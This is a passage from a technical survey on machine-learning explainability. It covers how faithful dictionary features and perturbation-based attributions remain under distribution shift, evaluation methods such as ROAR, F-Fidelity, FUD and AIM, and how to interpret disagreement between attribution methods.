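With only four dimensions left, the simplified model agreed with the original on nearly all sequences whose nesting pattern had appeared in training. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfectly accurate, but the simplified model's predictions differed considerably from the original's. Someone who studied only the simplified model would therefore underestimate what the original had learned. Sequences with new patterns also tend to be longer, so Friedman and colleagues tested short and long sequences separately.

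Another simplification erred in the opposite direction. It put all of the model's attention on the best match instead of spreading it over several positions. The simplified model behaved like the original on new patterns, but not on sequences nested more deeply than any in training, where the original got about 75% of the brackets right and the simplified model did slightly better. This simplification isn't fitted to any data, so simplifying a model without using its training data doesn't guarantee that the result will match the model on new kinds of input.

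Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps when they tested larger models, trained to complete Java code, on more deeply nested Java and on JavaScript, PHP and Go. They suggest the problem is worse when a model must use one feature precisely, as in matching brackets, and milder when many nearby clues support the same prediction. A long review usually contains several clues to its sentiment, so results from sentiment classifiers may understate the problem for tasks that require more precision.

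### Dictionaries of internal features

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations inside a network instead of scoring parts of the input. At one layer of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, each token has an activation vector h of 768 numbers. An encoder turns this into a much longer list z, with one entry for each of 24,576 features, and sets nearly all the entries to zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activation from the few features that remain:

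$$\hat h = Wz + b$$

Each column of W is the direction that one feature adds to the activation, and the columns together form the dictionary. Training makes the reconstruction as accurate as possible while keeping most features off. Researchers then try to identify what each feature represents, for example by reading the texts that activate it. A transcoder is similar, but it reconstructs the output of a processing block from its input.

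A dictionary learns the directions that are common in the activations its training text produces. If activations had only two dimensions and the training text varied them only along the first, a dictionary could reconstruct them all with one direction. If new text produced the activation (3, 4), the dictionary would return (3, 0). This would lose 16/25, or 64%, of the activation's squared length, and any explanation based on the dictionary's features would leave out whatever the model does with the second dimension.

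The May 2026 paper *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* measures this kind of mismatch. It keeps the language model fixed and changes the text to web pages from after the model's training cutoff, company financial filings, or prompts designed to induce false statements. The mismatch is the distance between two sets of directions:

$$\Delta = \lVert \Pi_{\mathrm{OOD}} - \Pi_{\mathrm{dec}} \rVert_F$$

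Here Π_OOD projects onto the r directions in which activations on the new text are strongest, and Π_dec projects onto the r main directions of the dictionary. The distance Δ is 0 if the two sets span the same space, and is at most √(2r), which is 11.31 for the 64 directions used here. The paper proves that the avoidable loss from projecting activations onto the dictionary's main directions lies between two multiples of Δ². It calls Δ the "faithfulness gap", but the distance alone doesn't test what the model used to reach a prediction.

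These are the distances for GPT-2 Small:

| Text | Transcoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Same source as the dictionary's training text | 5.89 | 9.76 |
| Later web pages | 6.17 | 9.75 |
| Financial filings | 9.79 | 10.98 |
| Prompts that induce false statements | 9.97 | 10.95 |

The transcoder's mismatch grew by about two thirds on the filings and the misleading prompts. The sparse autoencoder's mismatch was already near the measure's maximum in-domain, so it had little room to grow on the new text.

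### Repairing a dictionary without retraining

The Geometry-Adaptive Explainer (GAE) adjusts an existing dictionary to new text. It first rotates the dictionary so that its main directions match those of the new activations. In most of the experiments, it then refits the decoder to reconstruct those activations, with penalties for moving too far from the rotated version. The encoder stays the same, so the same features are active with the same strengths. GAE needs about 2,000 activations from the new text and no labels.

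The main test is a form of comprehensiveness that removes the 32 most important features instead of words. Unlike the version for text, it can exceed 1. These are the results for GPT-2 Small with a transcoder:

| Dictionary | Later web pages | Financial filings | Misleading prompts | Time to adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.017 | 1.025 | 0.737 | none |
| Fine-tuned on the new text | 0.984 | 1.117 | 0.579 | about 2 minutes |
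| Retrained on the new text | 1.118 | 1.034 | 0.528 | about 39 minutes |
| With a second dictionary for its errors (SAEBoost) | 1.476 | 1.542 | 0.921 | about 39 minutes |
| GAE | 1.494 | 1.618 | 0.963 | 0.5 seconds |

GAE also beat two other baselines, one that gave more weight to unusual training examples and one that trained on text generated by the model itself. It beat SAEBoost by only a small margin but takes far less computation. Retraining on the new text made the score on the misleading prompts much worse.

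With sparse autoencoders, GAE again had the highest comprehensiveness on GPT-2 Small. On Pythia-1.4B, a somewhat larger model, retraining narrowly beat GAE on later web pages (1.681 to 1.677). GAE helped much less on Llama-3.1-8B, the largest model in the study. It raised comprehensiveness on the misleading prompts from 0.7892 to 0.7936, which may not matter in practice.

These scores show that GAE can improve on an unchanged dictionary, but they don't show how much faithfulness the dictionary lost on new data, because the main results include no in-domain scores. The main results also lack a baseline for removing random features. GAE's settings were chosen separately for each kind of new text, partly by comprehensiveness on held-out examples, which favours GAE on that measure.

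The geometric explanation for the improvement is also incomplete, because a smaller mismatch is not a reliable sign of a more faithful dictionary. For the GPT-2 transcoder on the misleading prompts, rotating the dictionary brought the mismatch to zero but lowered comprehensiveness from 0.74 to 0.44. Refitting the decoder alone raised comprehensiveness to 0.85 but left most of the mismatch in place. Doing both gave the best score, 0.96. For the GPT-2 sparse autoencoders, however, rotation alone worked well enough that the final version of GAE skipped the refit.

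Adapting a dictionary can also change what its features mean. When GPT-2 had to predict the word "American", the same three features were active before and after adaptation, with the same strengths. Their combined effect favoured unrelated words over nationalities by 0.55 before adaptation, and nationalities over unrelated words by 1.39 afterwards. The adapted dictionary's description is more plausible, though this is a single example. Any labels given to those features using the original dictionary would need to be checked again.

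## Removing words or pixels without misleading the model

If a classifier trained on film reviews becomes less confident when we delete "amazing" from a review, it may have lost evidence, or it may be reacting to an input that the deletion has made unlike its training data. A restaurant review already differs from that data, so the deletion adds a second shift. Researchers have tried training models on incomplete inputs, so that gaps become familiar, and filling the gaps with something less disruptive than a blank. They have tested these remedies in-domain, so we mostly have to infer how well they work out-of-domain.

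### Why strange inputs are a problem

Hase and colleagues think that uncertainty about why a trained model's confidence fell is too weak an objection to explaining that model. A trained model is a fixed function, so if its prediction changes when we replace some words, replacing those words caused the change. Asking what it would have predicted if it had been trained on inputs with words replaced means asking about a different model.

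Their own objection is based on people's expectation that importance scores reflect what the model learned from its data. Suppose someone trains BERT on a sentiment dictionary to classify single words as positive or negative, then measures each word's importance by replacing it with a mask token, a placeholder for a hidden word. Every altered input is then the same single mask token. Because this token never appeared in the sentiment data, the model can't have learned from that data what to predict for it. The prediction depends mostly on the random seed, the training settings and the model's prior (the tendencies it had before it saw the sentiment data).

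In a hypothetical example, two models from different training runs both give "superb" a 0.95 probability of being positive, but the first gives the mask token 0.50 and the second gives it 0.90. The importance of "superb", measured as the difference between these probabilities, is therefore 0.45 in the first model and 0.05 in the second, although both learned the same thing about the word.

The effect should be smaller when most of a review remains, but measuring sufficiency often leaves only one or two words, which is close to the single-word case. The owner of a website that often cuts reviews short may still want to know how the classifier responds to fragments, even if the response varies with the random seed. But such a response is a poor guide to which words the classifier learned to rely on.

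### Choosing what to put in the gap

Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing a word:

- cutting it out, so that the text gets shorter
- replacing it with the mask token
- replacing the numbers that encode it with zeros
- setting the model's attention to ignore it
- averaging the model's predictions over words that a language model considers likely in that position

The model's accuracy after random removal of 20, 50 or 80% of the words served as a measure of how strange the altered texts were to it. Accuracy fell least when words were removed using the mask token or the attention setting. With BERT on SST-2, replacing words with zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than replacing them with mask tokens. With RoBERTa on the same data, deleting words lowered accuracy by up to 4.72 points more than using the attention setting.

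Averaging over likely words was regularly more than ten points worse than the best option, which is surprising because this method produces the most natural text. The measure may partly explain this. In "the food was amazing", a likely replacement for "amazing" is "awful", and a good classifier should change its prediction after that swap. Accuracy can therefore fall because the new words add new evidence, even if the text is ordinary.

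For large language models too, Basu and Chakraborty found that measured faithfulness differed by up to 44 percentage points depending on how they removed words. Deletion typically inflated the estimates on short texts, but the pattern reversed on long ones. They advise comparing results across several ways of removing words instead of relying on a single score.

### Training on masked copies

Hase and colleagues' main remedy is to train the model on masked copies of the texts as well, which could also help separate fragility from low confidence. The copies keep only 5, 10, 20 or 50% of their tokens, and they double the number of texts to process. This training lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average, but it raised accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points, and the choice of replacement for those words then made almost no difference.

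The explanation scores changed a great deal as well. These are sufficiency scores on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs for logical inference. They are in the original form, here in percentage points, so lower is better:

| Method | Ordinary BERT | BERT trained on masked copies |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel Local Search | −1.65 | 14.16 |
| Anchors | 11.93 | 30.96 |
| LIME | 20.00 | 27.08 |
| Integrated Gradients | 43.76 | 32.91 |

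Anchors looks for a few words that almost always keep the prediction the same when other words vary. On SNLI, it had better sufficiency than LIME with the ordinary model but worse with the retrained one. LIME had the better sufficiency with both kinds of model on the other four datasets in the main results. LIME's comprehensiveness was lower with the retrained model on all five datasets, for example falling from 52 to 36 points on BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions.

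Hase and colleagues designed Parallel Local Search, which tries many sets of words and keeps those with the best score. Its negative value means that ordinary BERT was more confident when it saw only the selected words than when it saw the full text. Even trying random sets and keeping the best gave −1.54. Hase and colleagues infer that unfamiliar inputs make the scores easier to optimise, because some fragment will push the model's confidence to an extreme. They recommend Parallel Local Search for models trained on masked copies. Its scores were the best, but they are weak evidence of faithfulness because a method that searches for good scores will tend to find them.

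Evaluators can test explanations on a model trained with masked copies of its data, in which some words or pixels are hidden. The scores apply to the deployed model only if the organisation trained that model this way from the start, as researchers now do with some language models. Retraining a model just to evaluate explanations produces scores for the retrained model instead.

### Removing features and retraining

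Hooker and colleagues proposed a more drastic solution in 2019, called remove and retrain (ROAR):

1. Explain the model's prediction for every example in the training, validation and test data.
2. Remove a fixed share of the highest-scoring features from each example.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered data.
4. Measure the new model's accuracy. A larger fall counts in favour of the explanation method.

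Comparing five methods at nine shares of features removed takes 45 new models, before adding a random baseline. The results were also hard to believe, because many popular attribution methods did no better than random. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin et al., AAAI 2026) reproduced this on three datasets of small images. With 90% of the features removed, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and plain gradients all scored worse than random.

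They trace the problem to information that remains after the removal. Suppose a bird classifier relies only on beaks, and an explanation correctly highlights the beak. A new model trained on images without beaks can learn to recognise birds by their wings. Its accuracy stays high, so ROAR gives the correct explanation a poor score. To score well on ROAR, a method has to find everything useful for the task, including features that the original model ignored.

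Negative attributions make this worse. Suppose a patch of coloured fabric raises a model's raw output for "kite" by 1 and its raw output for "parachute" by 2. If the two outputs were equal before, the probability of "kite" falls from 0.50 to 0.27, so the patch gets a negative score for "kite" even though it is part of the kite. ROAR removes the highest scores first, so the patch stays in the image, and the new model can learn to recognise kites from it.

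Removing features by the absolute value of their scores handles the negative attributions but not the wings. Cai and colleagues therefore prefer to keep the highest-scoring features, remove the rest, and count higher accuracy as better. They also replace full retraining with fine-tuning. The version that needs the least compute, KAFT-C, adjusts only the model's final classification layer, using 10% of the training data and 10% of the training epochs. It is about 100 times as fast as keeping the top features and retraining in full.

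With the revised tests, Integrated Gradients beat the other two methods on all three sets of small images. Cai and colleagues take this as support for the tests, because theory had led them to expect it. The reasoning is partly circular, since people use such tests to find out whether a method that is good in theory works in practice. On ImageNet, they measured the gap between the accuracy curves for keeping and removing the important features. For Integrated Gradients, the gap was 21.5 with ResNet-50 but only 3.3 with a transformer called SwinT. A version that averages over noisy copies of the image scored about 30 with both. They attribute the low SwinT score to Integrated Gradients, which may be right, but this result alone can't rule out a flaw in the test.

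ROAR never tests the deployed model. KAFT-C comes closer to doing so because it keeps all the layers that process the image and changes only how the model turns their output into a class.

### Fine-tuning a copy with random masks

When a model is retrained on inputs with the highlighted parts removed, the shape of the removed region can also reveal the label. If an explanation highlights the outline of a cat, removing those pixels leaves a cat-shaped hole that the new model can learn to recognise. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by fine-tuning a copy of the model on inputs with randomly chosen parts missing. The same copy works for every explanation method, so F-Fidelity needs much less computation than ROAR.

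They then remove a random part of the explanation instead of all of it, and never remove more than the copy saw missing in training. If an input has n features and the explanation highlights s of them, the number removed is

$$\min(\alpha s,\; \beta n)$$

where α is the share of the explanation to remove and β is the largest share of the input removed during fine-tuning. For a 200-word review with 40 highlighted words, α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, this gives min(20, 10) = 10 words. Repeating the draw and averaging the results reduces the effect of chance.

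To check the test itself, Zheng and colleagues took an explanation from an established method and replaced more and more of it with noise. An explanation with less noise should score better, so they knew the right order in advance. The table gives the correlation between that order and the scores when they removed important features first. The signs are reversed from the original so that 1 is a perfect result and −1 is exactly backwards:

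| Images | Explanation | Ordinary removal | ROAR | Partial removal, no fine-tuning | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet | SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Grad-CAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the second row, ordinary removal and ROAR ranked the explanations in nearly the reverse of the correct order. F-Fidelity did best, but partial removal without fine-tuning matched it in the other three rows. Partial removal has the advantage of working on the deployed model itself and requiring no training. Fine-tuning helped more on sensor data from boilers, where removing the least important features first gave a correlation of 0.53 for partial removal and 0.86 for F-Fidelity.

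F-Fidelity had almost no advantage on text. With a small recurrent network on SST-2 and BoolQ, ordinary removal, partial removal and F-Fidelity all recovered the correct order of the explanations, with average correlations of at least 0.99. Someone who scores explanations of short film reviews may therefore not need F-Fidelity. But this experiment only tested telling a clean explanation from a noisy version of itself, which is easier than ranking two different explanation methods, such as LIME and Integrated Gradients.

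### Filling gaps with a diffusion model

Blank pixels can still influence a model's prediction. *Faithfulness Under the Distribution* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that distinguishes black cats from white cats. Setting part of a black cat's image to zero makes those pixels black, which may strengthen the evidence that the test is supposed to remove.

Their method, FUD, fills the gaps with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by gradually removing noise. It works like this:

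1. Keep the pixels that the explanation ranks highest and replace the rest with random noise.
2. Let the diffusion model turn the noise into plausible image content, restoring the kept pixels after every step.
3. Near the end, also push the new content away from the class that the classifier predicted, so that the filling doesn't supply fresh evidence for it.
4. Record the classifier's confidence in the finished image, then repeat with fewer pixels kept.

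FUD leaves the classifier unchanged, so it tests the deployed model. FUD takes about four seconds per image with 100 diffusion steps, while blanking pixels is almost instant.

Zhu and colleagues checked the images with a detector of unfamiliar inputs based on the classifier's outputs. They measured the probability that the detector rates an altered image as more unfamiliar than an intact one, where 0.5 is chance. For ResNet-50, this was 0.90 with ordinary insertion and deletion and 0.69 with FUD, so the filled images were harder to detect but still far from indistinguishable. Because altered inputs are usually recognisable as artificial, someone can deliberately build a model that behaves differently on them, which makes perturbation-based explanations misleading.

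FUD changed the ranking of eleven attribution methods. Iterative Search Attribution came first on insertion but tenth on FUD, while a variant of Integrated Gradients that starts from the model's decision boundary rose from fifth to first. Confidence also fell more steadily as FUD removed pixels. Zhu and colleagues consider the new ranking more trustworthy, and the realistic images and smooth curves are good signs. But the researchers couldn't confirm the ranking because they had no independent knowledge of which methods were faithful.

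The push away from the predicted class also complicates the test because it uses the classifier's own gradients, much as an attack on the classifier would. When confidence falls, part of the drop may come from content the test added against the prediction, not only from the pixels it removed.

### Replacing features with adversarial values

In *AIM*, Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026) use an adversarial attack deliberately. They make an adversarial copy of each input by changing it slightly, in ten steps, in directions that increase the model's error. They set the size of the change so that accuracy on the full copies falls to about chance. To "remove" a feature, they replace its value with the one from the adversarial copy. If the explanation is faithful, accuracy should fall faster when they replace the highest-ranked features first than when they replace the lowest-ranked first.

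AIM leaves the model unchanged and needs no generator or retraining, only one adversarial copy per input. Hsieh and colleagues compared it with replacing features by zeros and with interpolating from neighbouring values, on images, sound and electrical recordings from the brain (EEG). These methods of explanation came first in each case:

| Input | Adversarial values (AIM) | Interpolation | Zeros |
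|---|---|---|---|
| Images | SmoothGrad-CAM++ | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM |
| Sound, waveform | Gradient, absolute | Integrated Gradients, absolute | Integrated Gradients, absolute |
| Sound, spectrogram | SmoothGrad, absolute | Gradient | SmoothGrad |
| EEG, by location | SmoothGrad-Squared | Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients |
| EEG, by time | SmoothGrad-Squared | Input times gradient, absolute | Integrated Gradients |
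| EEG, by frequency | Gradient | SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad |

The best explanation method under AIM was never the best under interpolation or zeros. On spectrograms, the best methods under interpolation and zeros were among the worst under AIM. A team that tested explanations with only one kind of replacement would not have seen this disagreement.

Hsieh and colleagues offer two reasons to trust AIM. First, with AIM, random importance values generally scored closer to zero, which is the correct score for them. Second, in 30 of 48 combinations of data, model and feature type, AIM's ranking of explanation methods was the most consistent between removing the most important features first and removing the least important first. On images, AIM was the most consistent in only five of nine cases, and interpolation was in the other four. Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that a consistent test can still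 be biased.

AIM may favour explanation methods that measure the size of the model's gradients, because it follows those gradients to find its adversarial values. Plain or smoothed gradients won five of the six comparisons under AIM, but only two of six under interpolation and two under zeros. AIM may be detecting which parts of the input most easily change the model's prediction, which need not be the parts the prediction was based on. Hsieh and colleagues did not test language models, and words can't change by small amounts the way pixels can.

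### Using these tests outside the training domain

In-domain, a realistic altered input is usually also familiar to the model. Out-of-domain, it may be realistic but unfamiliar, or the reverse. Suppose we want to replace "soup" in "The soup was cold", a sentence from a restaurant review given to a film-review classifier. A generator trained on film reviews might suggest "ending". This word is familiar to the classifier but doesn't fit a restaurant review, and "The ending was cold" may add a criticism that the classifier can detect. A generator trained on restaurant reviews might suggest "coffee", which fits the review but is about as unfamiliar to the classifier as "soup".

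"Coffee" seems the better choice for testing explanations of restaurant reviews because it leaves the altered review roughly as strange as the original. A change in confidence is then less likely to come from added strangeness. Training a generator to make such replacements requires text from the new domain but no labels. The generator in FUD learned from ImageNet photographs, so it might fill gaps in X-rays with the wrong kind of content. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a generator for time series with a penalty for departing from the distribution of the data. If that distribution comes from an old period, the penalty would pull altered inputs from a new period back towards the old one.

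The other remedies have different limitations:

| Test | Model tested | Use on a new domain |
|---|---|---|
| Masked-copy training | Deployed model, if trained this way | Needs no new labels, but the model has practised only on gaps in old-domain text |
| ROAR | A new model for each method and share removed | Needs labels, and retraining on the new domain removes the shift that the test should examine |
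| KAFT-C | Deployed model with an altered final layer | Has the same problem as ROAR to a lesser degree |
| F-Fidelity | A fine-tuned copy | Needs labels to fine-tune on the new domain, and may fail there if fine-tuned only on the old one |
| Partial removal | Deployed model | Needs no training, but small gaps may still be strange |
| FUD | Deployed model | Needs a generator suited to the new domain |
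| AIM | Deployed model | Needs labels and a new setting for the size of the change |

Partial removal and AIM measure accuracy, so they need labels. A team without labels could measure agreement with the model's original predictions instead, as sufficiency and comprehensiveness do.

Li and colleagues' REGEX results give some indirect evidence that the effect of training on masked inputs carries over to a new domain. Their SST-trained model's random comprehensiveness did not rise on IMDB or Yelp, while the ordinary model's did. But REGEX changes the training in other ways too, so a comparison with a model trained only on masked copies would give clearer evidence.

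Until someone makes that comparison, the easiest safeguard is to repeat an out-of-domain test with at least two kinds of replacement, such as mask tokens and deletion, and to score random importance values under each. If scaled attention beats LIME with mask tokens but loses to it with deletion, the scores don't justify choosing either method.

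## Deciding what to do when methods disagree

When faithfulness scores aren't enough to choose a method, people may have conflicting explanations of the same prediction. Suppose a classifier trained on film reviews labels a restaurant review negative, and LIME highlights "cold" while Integrated Gradients highlights "waiter". Before choosing between them, it helps to know how much the explanations differ and whether the two methods measure the same thing.

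### Measuring disagreement

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) asked 25 data scientists what they count as a disagreement. All but one said that importance values from different methods aren't directly comparable, since LIME's coefficients and SHAP values, for example, are different quantities. Most instead compare which features rank highest, in what order, and whether each counts for or against the prediction.

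Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Four of them compare the top k features of each explanation, ranked by the size of their scores regardless of sign:

- Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that both explanations have in common.
- Sign agreement counts only the common features that have the same sign in both.
- Rank agreement counts only the common features that have the same rank in both.
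- Signed rank agreement requires the same sign and the same rank.

The other two measures, rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement, cover all the features or any set the user picks. Rank correlation is Spearman's correlation between the two explanations' feature rankings. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

Here are two invented explanations for the sentence "Cold soup but very kind waiter", which a classifier has called positive:

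| Word | Method A | Rank in A | Method B | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kind | +0.50 | 1 | +0.25 | 3 |
| cold | −0.40 | 2 | +0.35 | 2 |
| very | +0.30 | 3 | +0.45 | 1 |
| but | +0.15 | 4 | +0.20 | 4 |
| waiter | +0.10 | 5 | +0.05 | 6 |
| soup | −0.05 | 6 | −0.10 | 5 |

With k = 3, both methods pick the same three words, so feature agreement is 1. Two of the three have the same sign, so sign agreement is 0.67. Only "cold" has the same rank, so rank agreement is 0.33. But "cold" has opposite signs, so signed rank agreement is 0. Over all six words, the rank correlation is 0.71, and 11 of the 15 pairs are in the same order, which gives a pairwise rank agreement of 0.73. Agreement between the two explanations therefore ranges from 0 to 1, depending on the measure. Someone who sees only the highlighted words would notice no conflict, although the methods disagree about whether "cold" helped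 or hurt the prediction.

These measures need a random baseline as much as faithfulness scores do. With n features, two random rankings have an average feature agreement of k/n and an average rank agreement of 1/n, which are 0.50 and 0.17 in the example.

### How often methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, Kernel SHAP, plain gradients, input times gradient, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. Their two tabular datasets were COMPAS, with seven features about criminal defendants, and German Credit, with twenty about loan applicants. They used logistic regression, a small neural network, a random forest and boosted trees for the tabular data, a recurrent network for news articles from AG News, and ResNet-18 for photographs.

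For the neural network on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for several defendants. On the news articles, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1 for the top 11 words. On photographs, the results depended on whether the methods scored whole segments of the image or single pixels. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored segments, and 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored pixels.

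They suggest that disagreement may get worse as the number of features grows. Part of this pattern is arithmetic. On COMPAS they compared the top five of seven features, so random rankings would have a feature agreement of 0.71 on average, and no two rankings could score below 0.60. On the news articles, the top 11 words were about a quarter of the text, so the random level is about 0.25. Plain gradients and input times gradient scored 0.61 there, which is a much better sign of real agreement than the same score would be on COMPAS.

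On the tabular data, plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and input times gradient with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. This probably reflects what the methods measure. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad measure how sensitive the output is to a feature. Input times gradient also multiplies that sensitivity by the feature's value, and Integrated Gradients multiplies it by the feature's distance from a reference value.

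### How practitioners choose

Of the 25 data scientists, 21 (84%) said they had often seen methods disagree. All 25 worked for American technology or finance companies and already used these methods, so the figure may not hold for practitioners in general.

In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network to 25 people from universities and industry. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose Kernel SHAP 66.7% of the time it was an option and input times gradient only 7.0%. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or publication date, another third concerned how well the explanation matched their intuition, and 23% concerned the suitability of LIME and SHAP for tabular data.

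Fourteen of the participants had seen explanation methods disagree in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to decide, and two proposed measuring something such as faithfulness. The paper's statement that 86% use arbitrary heuristics or don't know what to do is therefore based on 12 of 14 people.

Users who choose by intuition pick the explanation that seems more plausible. This is especially risky out-of-domain, where the model may rely on the wrong words. If the film classifier called the restaurant review negative because of "waiter", a faithful explanation would look odd, and a user who trusted intuition would reject it for one that highlighted "cold".

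### Why methods differ

*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) argues that methods disagree mainly because they measure effects differently, not because some produce worse explanations. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) makes a similar point. It treats LIME, SHAP and the common gradient methods as ways to approximate the model near one input with a simpler function. The approximations can differ because the methods define "near" differently.

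A small example shows how much this matters. Suppose a classifier's score for "negative" is 1 if a review contains "rude" or "cold" or both, plus 0.3 if it contains "slow". We take a review with all three words, make many copies in which each word is missing with probability q, and fit a linear model to the scores. This is LIME without its extra weighting of close copies. The coefficient of "rude" is exactly q, because "rude" makes a difference only when "cold" is missing:

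| Probability that a word is missing | "rude" | "cold" | "slow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

"Slow" ranks first when few words are missing and last when many are. Both rankings describe the model correctly. "Slow" is the only word whose removal alone would lower the score, but "rude" contributes more when it appears without the others.

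The choice of reference can reverse the sign of a feature's attribution. If a loan model adds one point for every £10,000 of income, an applicant who earns £40,000 gets +4 for income against a reference of zero, but −1 against an average income of £50,000. Someone who uses an average as the reference in a new domain therefore has to decide whether to calculate it from the old data or the new.

Two correct SHAP calculations can also differ because they treat missing features differently. Suppose the loan model uses only salary, but every applicant's bonus is a fixed share of salary. The interventional version fills in missing features without regard to the known ones, so bonus gets no credit. The conditional version infers missing features from the known ones, and because salary can be worked out from bonus, each gets half the credit. If bonuses no longer followed salaries in a new domain,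 the conditional values would change even though the model had not.

Methods may also explain different outputs, such as a raw score and a probability. This too can reverse the sign of an attribution, as in the kite and parachute example. Some disagreement is unavoidable because no method can have every property that users want, according to a theorem that Sarpong and Commey cite.

### Finding out whether a disagreement is real

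Sarpong and Commey propose four steps for investigating a disagreement:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output and score the same units, for example whole words and not pieces of words.
2. Compare the references and the ways of treating missing features.
3. Estimate each method's approximation error by comparing its result with one from a run that uses more computation.
4. Call the disagreement substantive only if the first three steps don't account for it.

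For the restaurant review, this would mean adding up the Integrated Gradients scores for the pieces of each word, making sure both methods explain the probability of "negative", and rerunning LIME with many more copies of the text. If LIME's top word changes from "cold" to "waiter" in the rerun, the conflict came from too little sampling.

A disagreement can pass all these checks without either method being wrong. In the min(x₁, x₂) example, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley calculation disagreed even though they explained the same output with the same reference and no approximation error. Sarpong and Commey also state a stricter principle, that a disagreement is evidence about the model only if the methods share their path and perturbations as well. Few pairs of different methods would meet that standard.

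If methods still disagree after the checks, the choice often depends on what the user wants to know. In the example with "rude", "cold" and "slow", a user who wants to know which single deletion would lower the score needs the ranking that starts with "slow", while one who wants a short rationale that preserves most of the score needs "rude" or "cold". The user can then test whether deleting "slow" lowers the score by rerunning the model, ideally with more than one kind of replacement for the word.

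### Changing only the perturbation

In *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, Schlegel and Hänsch (2026) kept the model, images and basic method the same and changed only how they perturbed the images. Their model marks flooded areas in satellite radar images. They altered one patch of an image at a time and measured how much the predicted probability of water changed in the rest of the area the model had marked as water. A fall meant the patch had supported the prediction, and a rise meant the patch had counted against it.

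In one group of images with wide rivers and large stretches of water, replacing patches with the average background value made water appear to support the prediction and background appear to count against it. Shuffling the pixels within each patch gave the opposite result. Replacing a patch removes its water, while shuffling keeps the pixel values and changes only their arrangement, so shuffling mostly tests whether the model relies on texture and shorelines. Filling patches with the darkest value in the image data made the background look most important nearly everywhere, probably because water is also dark in radar images.

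Schlegel and Hänsch then tested the explanations by removing the highest-scoring regions first. Explanations based on the background average did better than those based on shuffling for images with wide rivers, but worse for images with narrow rivers or scattered water. They conclude that no perturbation is more faithful in general, and they suspect that some of shuffling's good scores are coincidental, because it breaks up shorelines. They had only 44 test images for five groups, so the evidence for each kind of scene is thin. The test results also depended on what replaced the removed regions, and when they tried random noise, the model treated those regions as water.

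### Changing only the attribution method

Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, compared three networks that classify chest X-rays. They explained each network at two stages of training, first with most of its layers frozen and then after fine-tuning. They measured stability as the area highlighted at both stages divided by the area highlighted at either, using two relatives of Grad-CAM:

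| Network | Stability with LayerCAM | Stability with Grad-CAM++ | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 97.3% |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 93.6% |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 97.3% |

InceptionV3 is the most stable network according to LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 according to Grad-CAM++. Only the top two networks change places, although Elangovan and Ting call this a complete reversal. The result still supports their main point that a claim about a network's stability should name the attribution method.

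Their advice to prefer DenseNet201 is less convincing. Its explanations are about equally stable with both methods, but the methods may still highlight different parts of an X-ray. DenseNet201 also made more than twice as many errors as the other two networks (6.4% against 2.7%). And if fine-tuning changes what a network relies on, a faithful explanation should change too, so high stability isn't always good. The study compares two stages of training on the same kind of X-ray, so it doesn't show what would happen with images from another hospital.

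A second attribution method can't resolve every conflict between explanations. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that when models make the same predictions but have different explanations, the main cause is the type of model. In such cases, each explanation may be faithful to its own model.

### Averaging the explanations

Averaging the two methods' scores can produce a result that neither method supports. In the six-word example, both methods rank "cold" second, but averaging its scores of −0.40 and +0.35 gives −0.025, which makes it the least important word in the sentence. Averaging the absolute values would keep "cold" near the top but hide the disagreement about its sign. The scores also need a common scale first, or the method with the larger numbers will dominate the average.

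Averaging makes more sense when the differences are random. Repeated runs of LIME on the same text differ because each run uses different randomly altered copies of the text, and averaging ten independent runs cuts the variance of the scores to a tenth. Averaging does not reduce errors that all ten runs share, such as those caused by the model's reaction to texts with missing words.

An average of different methods is worth using only if it does better than the best single method. Scaled attention did best on every test in the cross-domain review experiment, so averaging it with the weaker methods would probably have made the explanations worse. This is a guess, because Chrysostomou and Aletras did not score an average.

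### Training models so that explanations agree

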